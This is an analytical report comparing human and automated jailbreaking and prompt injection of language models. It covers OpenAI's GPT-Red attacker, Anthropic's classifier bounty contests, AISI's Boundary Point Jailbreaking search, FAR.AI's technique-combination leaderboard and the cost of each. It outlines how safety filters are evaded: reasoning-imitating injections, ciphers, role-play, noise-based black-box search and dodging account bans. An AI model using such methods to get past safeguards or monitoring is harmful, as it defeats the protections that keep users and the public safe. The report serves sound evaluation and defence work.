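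People who solved a puzzle by hand were also faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. This is weak evidence that working by hand is quicker, because people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, and the clock started at a person's first attempt, so the times include breaks and any manual attempts before the program. The published times are also inconsistent. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as 5.2 times as fast, but their medians give a ratio of 7.7. They also report a typical manual solving time for the database puzzle, although their table lists no manual solves of it.

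### An attacker that OpenAI trained

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most expensive automated attacker so far. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by reinforcement learning against a group of defender models that were training at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when a prompt injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

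OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the prompt injection contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

The 13% is probably not the result for the crowd as a whole. In the original contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model. Participants together must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of its scenarios. The 13% could be the whole crowd's result only if OpenAI's copy used different scenarios or a stricter test of success.

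Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. They started from scenarios that came with human-written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The 13% is therefore probably the average success rate of individual human attacks when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. This reading also fits their finding that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack with no chance to test it. One untested attack could plausibly match the average contest entry but is unlikely to match the combined efforts of 464 people.

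Some of those human attacks may also have been written for a different target. The collection that Dziemian and colleagues built from the contest has up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, so most of its attacks were made against models other than GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used that collection, GPT-Red could revise its attacks against the target, while many of the human attacks had been developed against other models. Nasr and colleagues' 100% is the best result from hundreds of people, whereas OpenAI's 13% seems to be an average over single attacks, which makes people look much weaker.

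The conditions also differed in other ways.

| | People in the original contest | GPT-Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the target | Didn't know which model they faced | Had trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5 |
| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict if they asked for one | A record of the target's actions, verdicts from judge models and often token probabilities |
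| Practice on GPT-5.1 | Fewer than 9,000 attempts in total, because the model joined late | Could test and revise each attack before submitting it |
| Target's reasoning | Switched off | Probably on, since OpenAI's other tests used high reasoning |

The average model in the contest received about 21,000 attempts, so the crowd had much less time to learn GPT-5.1's weaknesses than those of most other models.

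GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. It succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both could query the target the same number of times. In another test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that manages a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

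It is less clear that GPT-Red finds attacks that people don't. OpenAI describes one of GPT-Red's discoveries as a novel class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model treats it as its own. Contestants used the same idea in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. OpenAI reports success rates above 95% for GPT-Red's version on GPT-5.1. OpenAI tested direct rather than indirect prompt injection, so the rates can't be compared precisely, but GPT-Red may have gained more from refining a known idea than from inventing a new one. Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

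### Why the results disagree

The human figures alone count several different things.

| Target | People | Machine | What the human figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four defended versions of Llama 3 8B | 52–88% | 0–68% | Requests that up to three experts broke, taking turns |
| 29 AgentDojo scenarios | 100% | 69% | Scenarios that anyone in the crowd broke |
| The same 29 scenarios | 75% | 69% | Scenarios that the best individual broke |
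| 30 Crucible puzzles | 47.6% | 69.5% | Puzzles solved, averaged over everyone who tried by hand |
| GPT-5.1 in the copied contest | 13% | 84% | Probably single attacks that worked |

People look best when the success rate pools many of them or is based on only the most skilled, and worst when it averages over everyone or over every attack. This would happen even if people and machines were equally good. But the method of counting doesn't fully explain the Llama tests, where people won easily even though at most three worked on each request and the automated success rate pooled six attacks.

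The choice of target explains more of that result. The developers of the Llama defences had already reported single-digit success rates for automated single-prompt attacks. Li and colleagues were therefore testing algorithms on defences that had already withstood similar attacks, but conversations with skilled people were new to those defences. GPT-Red shows a related effect. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's average success rate against that model was below 4%. This doesn't show how a person would do against GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, and none of them worked, but those were static attacks developed against older models.

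The type of task also matters. In a prompt injection scenario, the attacker knows which action the agent has to take, and a program can check whether the agent took it. Crucible's puzzles have a hidden string that a program can recognise. In both cases, an automated attack can easily get reliable feedback. Answers to requests for harmful information are harder to score, because a judge has to decide whether they are specific, correct and complete. Kritz and colleagues had this problem when they used their attacker models to grade their own attacks, and the models graded failed attacks as successes.

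AgentDojo's scenarios are just as easy to check, but the search only matched a good individual red-teamer there. GPT-Red's better result may come partly from richer feedback and partly from its freedom to write programs that generate and combine attacks.

The automated attackers also span about three years, from GCG and PAIR to GPT-Red. Kritz and colleagues found that reasoning models learned from failed attempts faster than other models, so newer attackers get more out of each query. There is no reason to think that people improved as quickly in that time. The best automated attackers very probably now beat a typical contestant at prompt injection, but none of these studies shows that they beat the best people with the same money and feedback.

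### What a fair contest would hold fixed

Human and automated attackers should face the same version of a model, with the same filters and reasoning setting, in scenarios new to both. They should get the same number of turns and the same information about the target after each attempt. The same test of success should apply to both, and people should check a sample of the results by hand. Past experience is harder to equalise. If the algorithm has trained against models from the same developer, the human attackers should get time to practise on those models too.

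The budget should be in dollars, because equal numbers of queries would cost the two sides very different amounts. A person who sends one query a minute needs more than 13 hours to send 800, which costs about $1,330 at $100 an hour. If each automated query costs two cents, the same number costs $16, and the whole search could be repeated about 80 times for the price of the person's time. The organisers should state fixed costs separately, so that readers can include them or leave them out, depending on whether they care about the first attack or the thousandth.

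A group's results should be compared only with another group's results. If a scenario counts as broken when any of 50 people succeeds, the automated attack should get 50 independent runs, or as many as the same money buys. The organisers should also publish results for each person and each run, so that readers can compare the best person with the best run and the median person with the median run.

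The standard solution to Crucible's self-selection problem is to assign people at random to work by hand or with automation. Everyone should spend a set amount of time on every scenario, and time spent on failures should count. The contest also needs hundreds of scenarios, because with only 29, a difference of six percentage points between two attackers means very little.

Gray Swan's recurring prompt injection contest already has much of what a fair comparison between people and algorithms would need. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the contest's organisers design the scenarios to match the difficulty of real coding and computer-use tasks. An AI developer could enter its attacker model in the next round, under the same rules and with the same information about the target as the other contestants.

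## What does it take to break the best-defended systems, by hand and by machine?

Developers defend their models most heavily against requests about biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, hacking. On these subjects, a break can take an expert hours instead of minutes. Much of the published evidence concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output filters described earlier, because Anthropic has repeatedly paid people to attack them and published how many hours they spent.

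### What the filters add to safety training

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts on several versions of the system. A model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced that only to 14%, but adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because the red-teamers had reworded the questions so heavily that even a model that didn't refuse left out details the grader required.

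Anthropic trains the filters on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbid explaining how to acquire restricted ones. When people find a new kind of attack, Anthropic can revise the rules and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

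Keeping the filters separate from the model also makes it harder to tell what an attacker has broken. In 2026, a researcher shared what looked like jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable the filters, and that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5. This can happen when the filters detect a hacking request, because the older Opus 4.8 then answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 (2026).

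### The human record against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic invited 405 people to its first contest, which ran for two months. About 183 took an active part, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. None of the 113 reports met the standard for a universal jailbreak, which was ten sufficiently detailed answers from a single method. Nine described methods that got answers to more than six questions, but Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grader, for example by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the right details.

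The system in that contest was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to sell it. The result shows that filters can be very strict, but it doesn't show that a usable product can resist 4,720 hours of attack.

A second test, a public demo in February 2025, used filters meant to block questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on the classifiers, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, using techniques such as ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for incriminating words. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline.

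The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sums this up in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) as over 3,700 hours with one fully successful attack. That is accurate, but an attacker who only wanted the eight answers, and didn't mind adapting the method to each question, would count four successes, or one per 925 hours. The demo was also easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants straight away whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses while the demo was running.

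*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of the filters that Anthropic has since tested in similar contests, each with eight questions. The first version checks inputs and outputs separately. The second, the exchange filter, checks each answer together with the question, which makes coded language easier to catch. The third uses a lightweight filter to decide which conversations need one that takes more compute. In the newest, the lightweight filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity.

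| Version | Attempts | Jailbreaks answering at least six questions | Jailbreaks answering all eight | Time to find one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for the four |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours, for the one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average, for the five |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

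Strong filters have become practical. The newest version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that it adds about 1% to the computing required.

It is less certain that the newest version is harder to break. If it were exactly as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The result is almost no evidence that the newest version is harder to break than the two middle versions. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the prizes along the way.

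A system with a zero in the table may still be breakable. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The last column implies a very different cost from the contest totals. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the newest version, or $173,600 at $100 an hour, but the person who found its one serious weakness reported spending 30 hours, or $3,000. The larger figure includes the time of everyone who found nothing, and nobody could have known in advance who would succeed.

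Breaking the filters can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested two jailbreaks that split up a request and disguise the output. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker who kept searching could find a method that lowers the score less.

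### How long AISI's experts take

AISI's tests avoid some of the uncertainty about crowds because a small group of specialists attacks one system after another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) details the 40-fold rise mentioned earlier. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first and over seven hours to break the second. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $17 and $700.

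The testers broke the first system with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. The 40-fold rise therefore measures how much more effort it took to invent an attack than to reuse one. It is still real progress, since no public attack seems to have worked on the second system, but it comes from one pair of tests, and AISI's testers presumably became more skilled between them.

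Progress has been uneven across types of misuse and across companies. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones.

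These differences seem to depend on how much a company invests in defence rather than on how capable its model is. AISI compared models' GPQA scores with how well they resisted attacks from its agent contest with Gray Swan. More capable models tended to do slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). This fits what Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023, that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem. A more capable model can even be easier to break if it can read a language or code that the filter guarding it can't.

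In 2026, AISI reported that it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the times reported for biological misuse a year earlier, which suggests that OpenAI had extended its heavier protection to hacking, although the models and requests were different.

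AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of GPT-5.6's pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. By contrast, FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, though it broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes.

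OpenAI also used automated search to look for universal jailbreaks. According to its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At $2 an hour, 700,000 hours would cost $1.4 million. That is enough time for 1.4 million of the GCG searches in the earlier example, at half an hour each. The total isn't an estimate of what one break costs, because OpenAI was trying to find and fix as many weaknesses as it could, while an attacker needs only one.

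*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra (2026) says the company also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. These results aren't measured in hours, so it's hard to say how much longer an expert would now need to break Astra.

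### An automated attack that learns only whether it was blocked

Automated attacks can still get strong models to answer some harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but the best adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on roughly 11% of requests. This falls far short of a universal jailbreak in the subjects Anthropic protects most.

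In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack that does produce universal jailbreaks in those subjects. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for text that, when placed before a harmful question, stops the filter from blocking the question. The attack (BPJ) is fully black-box, and the only feedback it uses is whether the filter blocked each query.

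With yes-or-no feedback, all failed attempts normally look equally bad. BPJ gets around this in two ways. It starts with versions of the question partly garbled by random characters, which the filter blocks less often, and moves to clearer versions as the attack improves. At each stage, it also looks for test cases that some candidate attacks get past the filter and others don't, since only those cases show which candidate is better. In a trial on a simple filter, the two ideas together worked about five times as fast as the first alone, and random search never succeeded.

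Davies and colleagues then attacked two deployed systems, the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5's input filter, on questions about biological misuse. They scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. The figures are average scores, not the share of questions on which the attack succeeded, and they exclude queries that produced no output.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input filter |
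| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with it | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

With some basic extra prompting, the average score against Anthropic's system rose to 68%, and the score for the best of 50 tries rose to 80.4%. The researchers developed the attack on very few questions, but it worked on a wide range of others. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Anthropic also said it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against these filters.

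BPJ attacked only the filters, though. Davies and colleagues got past the model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found. They say the refusals are much easier to get past than the filters, which agrees with the small effect of safety training in Sharma's test. Their target was the system as it stood on 27 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began the trial of its newest version, so BPJ probably didn't face the filters in the last row of the earlier table.

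### Hundreds of thousands of queries are hard to hide

BPJ triggers the filters constantly, while a person working by hand might trigger them a few hundred times. Davies and colleagues could run it only because their accounts were exempt from bans. They say repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

Suppose the filter blocks a quarter of the 660,000 queries, the provider closes any account after 100 blocks, and each new account costs $5. The attacker would go through 1,650 accounts and spend $8,250 on them, 25 times the bill for the queries.

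The attacker could instead try to look like an ordinary customer. Anthropic's newest filters block about one ordinary query in 2,000, so an attacker with 165,000 blocked queries would have to send 330 million in total to match that rate. At BPJ's average price of a twentieth of a cent per query, this would cost $165,000.

AISI therefore recommends monitoring traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many queries, since a filter that judges each conversation separately can't detect a search in progress. But monitoring is most useful while the attacker is searching. Once the text exists, using it takes at most a few dozen tries per question, and someone else could use it from a new account. Both companies reproduced the attack and developed defences against it.

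### Why $370,000 against $330 is misleading

At $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours of the public demo cost $370,000, over 1,100 times BPJ's $330. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that machines now break the best defences a thousand times more cheaply than people do.

The $370,000 covers everyone who took part, including beginners, people who gave up and people who repeated one another's failed ideas. The $330 covers only the queries for BPJ, a method that already worked. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it, and AISI says that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The next table replaces these costs one at a time. It uses the 27 hours that people who found universal jailbreaks reported spending on Anthropic's separate filters, and assumes that BPJ takes 160 hours to reproduce and took 960 to invent.

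| What the comparison includes | By hand | BPJ | Cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the demo; BPJ's queries | $370,000 | $330 | BPJ, by about 1,100 times |
| The successful finder's hours; BPJ's queries | $2,700 | $330 | BPJ, by about 8 times |
| The finder's hours; BPJ's queries and reproduction | $2,700 | $16,330 | By hand, by about 6 times |
| The finder's hours; BPJ's queries and invention | $2,700 | $96,330 | By hand, by about 36 times |

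The second row is the fairest comparison, since it leaves out both the finder's years of practice and the work of inventing BPJ. It is the best guide to what one more search costs someone who already has the skill or the program, but it's still rough. The human figure leaves out skilled people who searched and found nothing, the two attacks faced different versions of the filters, and BPJ needed a person's jailbreak for the main model. Adding the invented cost of accounts would also raise BPJ's price to $8,580, making it more expensive than the work by hand again.

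Fixed costs matter less to an attacker who needs many searches, for example because the provider keeps patching. On the table's assumptions, someone who spends $16,000 reproducing BPJ saves $2,370 on each search and comes out ahead at the seventh. The inventor would come out ahead at the 41st. Davies and colleagues withheld their code and some details to keep BPJ expensive to reproduce. If a working version leaked, an attacker could skip most of that $16,000.

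BPJ shows that beating these filters does not take human ingenuity each time. People can design an attack program once, and the program can then carry out the attacks. The human record, with one full success in thousands of hours, had seemed to suggest otherwise.

### What a bounty reveals about the price

Anthropic raised its top prize from $15,000 in the first contest to $35,000 in the later ones. In the later contests, it also added 5% for every answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give, and paid less for methods that worked on fewer questions. OpenAI opened a public bounty for universal jailbreaks alongside GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

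Prizes are a poor guide to an attacker's costs, partly because an expert has to allow for the chance of failing. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $35,000 can expect $3,500 on average, which pays for 35 hours at $100 an hour. An unclaimed prize may only mean that skilled people had better uses for their time. Universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average against the separate filters and 100 against the exchange filter, so an expert could reasonably have declined to try.

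As in Gray Swan's contests, the payouts were probably less than the work was worth. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in the first contest and $15 in the demo. A criminal may value the answers at far more than $35,000, or may be able to sell the jailbreak to several buyers.

A claimed bounty is more informative than an unclaimed one, because it proves that at least one person could break the system and thought the reward made it worth trying. It doesn't show how much further that person could have gone. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants were paid for answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

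Prizes of this size make quick attacks more profitable than those that take a long time to develop. An expert with a good idea can earn $35,000 from a week's work. A team that spends 960 hours inventing something like BPJ would lose about $61,000 if it won only one top prize, though it might win several with the same method. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build such an attack. AISI built BPJ with a government budget, not for a prize.

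## How much does an expert's judgement lower the price of an automated search?

BPJ paired an automated search with a jailbreak that people had found, so its price doesn't show what the human part was worth. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI published in July 2026, comes closer to separating the two. It compares two ways of combining the same set of techniques to attack the same models. In one, a program combined them at random, and in the other, an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations by judgement. On the two models that broke, the red-teamer's combinations worked about 12 and 26 times as often as the random ones. The saving in money was probably much smaller, because an attacker who wants a reliable jailbreak also has to pay to test its reliability.

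### Two pools from the same 67 building blocks

FAR.AI took most of its techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers expected developers to have patched the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they kept the ideas and rewrote the text. The 67 techniques are of four kinds:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play.
- 21 augmentations, which add pressure or persuasion, such as a false claim of authority.
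- 17 transforms, which change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

An attack consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million combinations. The program drew 1,000 of them at random, and the red-teamer specified 500. Both pools covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the red-teamer could only choose what to add to each strategy.

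The red-teamer also didn't tailor the attacks to any model or domain, so the comparison measures what an expert knows before an attack starts. It leaves out much of what experts do during an attack, such as reading a refusal, guessing its cause and trying something else.

### Three rounds of testing

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Language models, mainly a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the requests, and the researchers selected and reviewed them. Half are technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the researchers tested in three rounds.

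| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for a model and domain if it passed the third round. The first round needs only 60,000 queries per model, and it separates strong attacks from weak ones quite well. If all requests were equally hard, an attack that works 75% of the time would pass the first round 97% of the time, while one that works 25% of the time would pass 11% of the time.

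GPT-5.4-mini graded each answer on how helpful it was, whether it addressed the original request and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it reached the threshold on all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. By their labels, the automated grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones.

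The missed jailbreaks matter because an attack must score at least 75% to qualify. If the grader missed 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that always worked would score about 76% and only just qualify. In biology, the grader missed a third, so the same attack would score 67% and not qualify. The misses are probably not random, since a strong attack gets fuller answers, which are easier to recognise as successes. Ten attacks did qualify in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. But the published counts are probably still too low, especially for biology.

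### What each pool found

The table counts a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Random hit rate | 6.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Expert hit rate | 77% | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
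| Average cost per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | – | – |

The expert pool's hit rate was 12 times that of random search on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, though the Gemini figure is rough because random search had only 18 successes there. Timm and colleagues say the expert pool found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks, but they are comparing raw counts. The hit rate is the better measure because the expert pool was half the size.

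The red-teamer's jailbreaks also worked in more domains. Many were universal in three or more, while most of the random ones were universal in only one. The average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain is $58, and neither pool produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

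Neither pool produced a success in any domain against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The expert pool's result is more informative. With no successes in 500 tries, its true hit rate is probably below 0.6%. If the red-teamer's choices are at least 12 times as likely to work as random ones on these models too, fewer than one random combination in 2,000 would work.

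The two companies seem to have reached zero in different ways. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's blocked most of the biology and hacking requests but few of the chemical ones, leaving the model to refuse those. Blocking this widely also inconveniences ordinary users. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave describes asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated it as a biology question and passed it to an older model.

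### What the red-teamer knew

The researchers can measure how much each technique helps by comparing the attacks in the random pool that include it with those that don't. The red-teamer relied on a small set of techniques that all raised the success rate, while random search often included others that lowered it or made no difference.

Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that a large part of the skill in choosing which techniques to combine is common sense. Some techniques duplicate each other, while others persuade the model in different ways. The rest of the skill comes from trial and error in earlier tests, which gives an expert a sense of which phrasing of a technique works best. If an expert picks three techniques that are each 20% more effective than average and their effects multiply, the combination is 73% more effective than a combination of three average ones.

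A program could probably learn some of this, as Zymet and colleagues' small network did from a judge's verdicts. FAR.AI's random pool contains the same kind of information, so a program that had tested a few hundred attacks could start to favour the better techniques. Those first tests would cost money, though, while the red-teamer already had the knowledge from earlier work. Someone using the published findings might need neither the tests nor the experience, since a short list of good techniques is easy to pass on.

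### From an average to the price of one jailbreak

The $58 for Grok is the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The total was therefore about $3,650. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also calculate what that attacker should expect to spend. The attacker tries random attacks one at a time, gives each a quick screen and runs a full test only on those that pass. The expected cost is

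price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried × redundancy.

- **Price per query** depends on the length of the text and the developer's price for using the model.
- **Queries per attack** is 8 for the screen, plus 95 more for each attack that passes it, making 103 in all. That many are needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. Halving the ten-point margin would require roughly four times as many.
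- **Attacks tried** is one divided by the average chance that an attack passes both tests. The formula discounts attacks near the threshold. One that scored exactly 75% counts as just over a third of a success, because it could easily fail if the attacker tested it again.
- **Redundancy** raises the price when the successful attacks share most of their techniques.

The last factor is hard to justify as a search cost. An attacker who tries attacks in random order will, on average, find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten unrelated ones. Redundancy matters more for patching, since one fix might stop all ten near-identical jailbreaks.

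The table gives the results for the four domains in which random search found universal jailbreaks, with and without the quick screen.

| | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screen | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

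These prices are higher than the simple averages. A universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok costs $24 by the simple average, which makes hacking its weakest domain, but $206 by the more detailed measure, the highest price of its four domains. Much of the difference is probably because the simple average counts near-copies and borderline successes in full. The models rank in the same order by both measures, but the domains do not.

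### The $14,200 floor

When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues use a standard statistical bound. If a pool produced no successes, the expected number was probably no more than three. Under this bound, a universal jailbreak in any domain on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,200, if one exists among attacks of this kind.

The $14,200 floor seems too high for an attacker who screens attacks. It is the same with and without the screen, which under the published formula could happen only if nearly every attack passed, and that is hard to believe for the two best-defended models. If almost none passed, the attacker would use 8 queries on each attack instead of 103, and the floor would fall to about $1,100. The floor for biology is also $14,200 on both Grok and Gemini, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per query.

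FAR.AI's claim that the cost varies by more than a hundredfold depends on this floor. The announcement compares $14,200 with $58, but these figures come from different measures. On the detailed measure and with the lower floor, an attacker would pay at least 11 times as much for Fable 5 as for Grok's cheapest domain, or at least 20 times as much without the screen. These are minimums, so the real gap could still be far more than a hundredfold, but the test doesn't establish that.

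### Why a twelvefold hit rate saves much less than twelvefold

An example shows how the queries needed to prove that an attack works limit the expert's saving. It uses the hit rates from the two pools and counts 8 queries for the screen and 103 for the full test. It leaves out redundancy, and the share of attacks that pass the screen is an assumption.

If 10% of random search's attacks on Grok pass the screen, the average attack takes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 queries. With a hit rate of 6.3%, one success takes 17.5 / 0.063 = 278 queries. If 80% of the red-teamer's attacks pass, the average attack takes 8 + 0.80 × 95 = 84 queries, and with a hit rate of 77%, one success takes 109. The red-teamer's attacks succeed 12 times as often, but random search needs only about 2.5 times as many queries per success.

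No method of choosing attacks could save much more. A successful attack still takes all 103 queries, so even someone who picked a working attack every time would cut the cost of random search by a factor of only 2.7. On a harder target, a larger share of the money goes on failed attacks, so an expert's judgement saves more.

| Target | Random: hit rate, pass the screen | Expert: hit rate, pass the screen | Queries per success, random | Queries per success, expert | Saving |
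| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3%, 10% | 77%, 80% | 278 | 109 | 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8%, 3% | 46.2%, 50% | 603 | 120 | 5 times |
| Invented harder model | 0.1%, 0.2% | 2.5%, 4% | 8,190 | 472 | 17 times |

The expert's advantage in hit rate is about the same in the last two rows, but the saving is more than three times as large on the harder model.

On an easy target, the quick screen saves more than the expert does. In FAR.AI's own figures, screening cuts the price by a factor of 5 to 11. Even a single trial query before the full test cuts the median price across domains from $925 to $129 for Grok and from $3,300 to $323 for Gemini. This takes no skill beyond dropping any attack that fails the trial query.

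The saving also has to cover the expert's wages. FAR.AI's first round sent at least 40,000 random-pool queries to each model, so it spent at most 9 cents per query on Grok and 12.5 cents on Gemini. At those prices, the expert saves at most about $15 per jailbreak on Grok, which would pay for 9 minutes of work at $100 an hour, and $60 on Gemini, which would pay for 36 minutes. At 10 cents a query, the saving on the invented model would pay for nearly eight hours at the same wage.

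Timm and colleagues don't price the red-teamer's time. If specifying the 500 attacks took 20 hours at $100 an hour, each attack cost $4. The red-teamer needs about 1.3 attacks per success on Grok, so each success would cost about $5, slightly less than with random search.

An attacker gains more from expert help if they skip the full test, start using an attack once it passes the screen, and drop it if it stops working. Without that test, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok takes 127 queries with random search and about 10 with the expert's choices, so the difference is again twelvefold.

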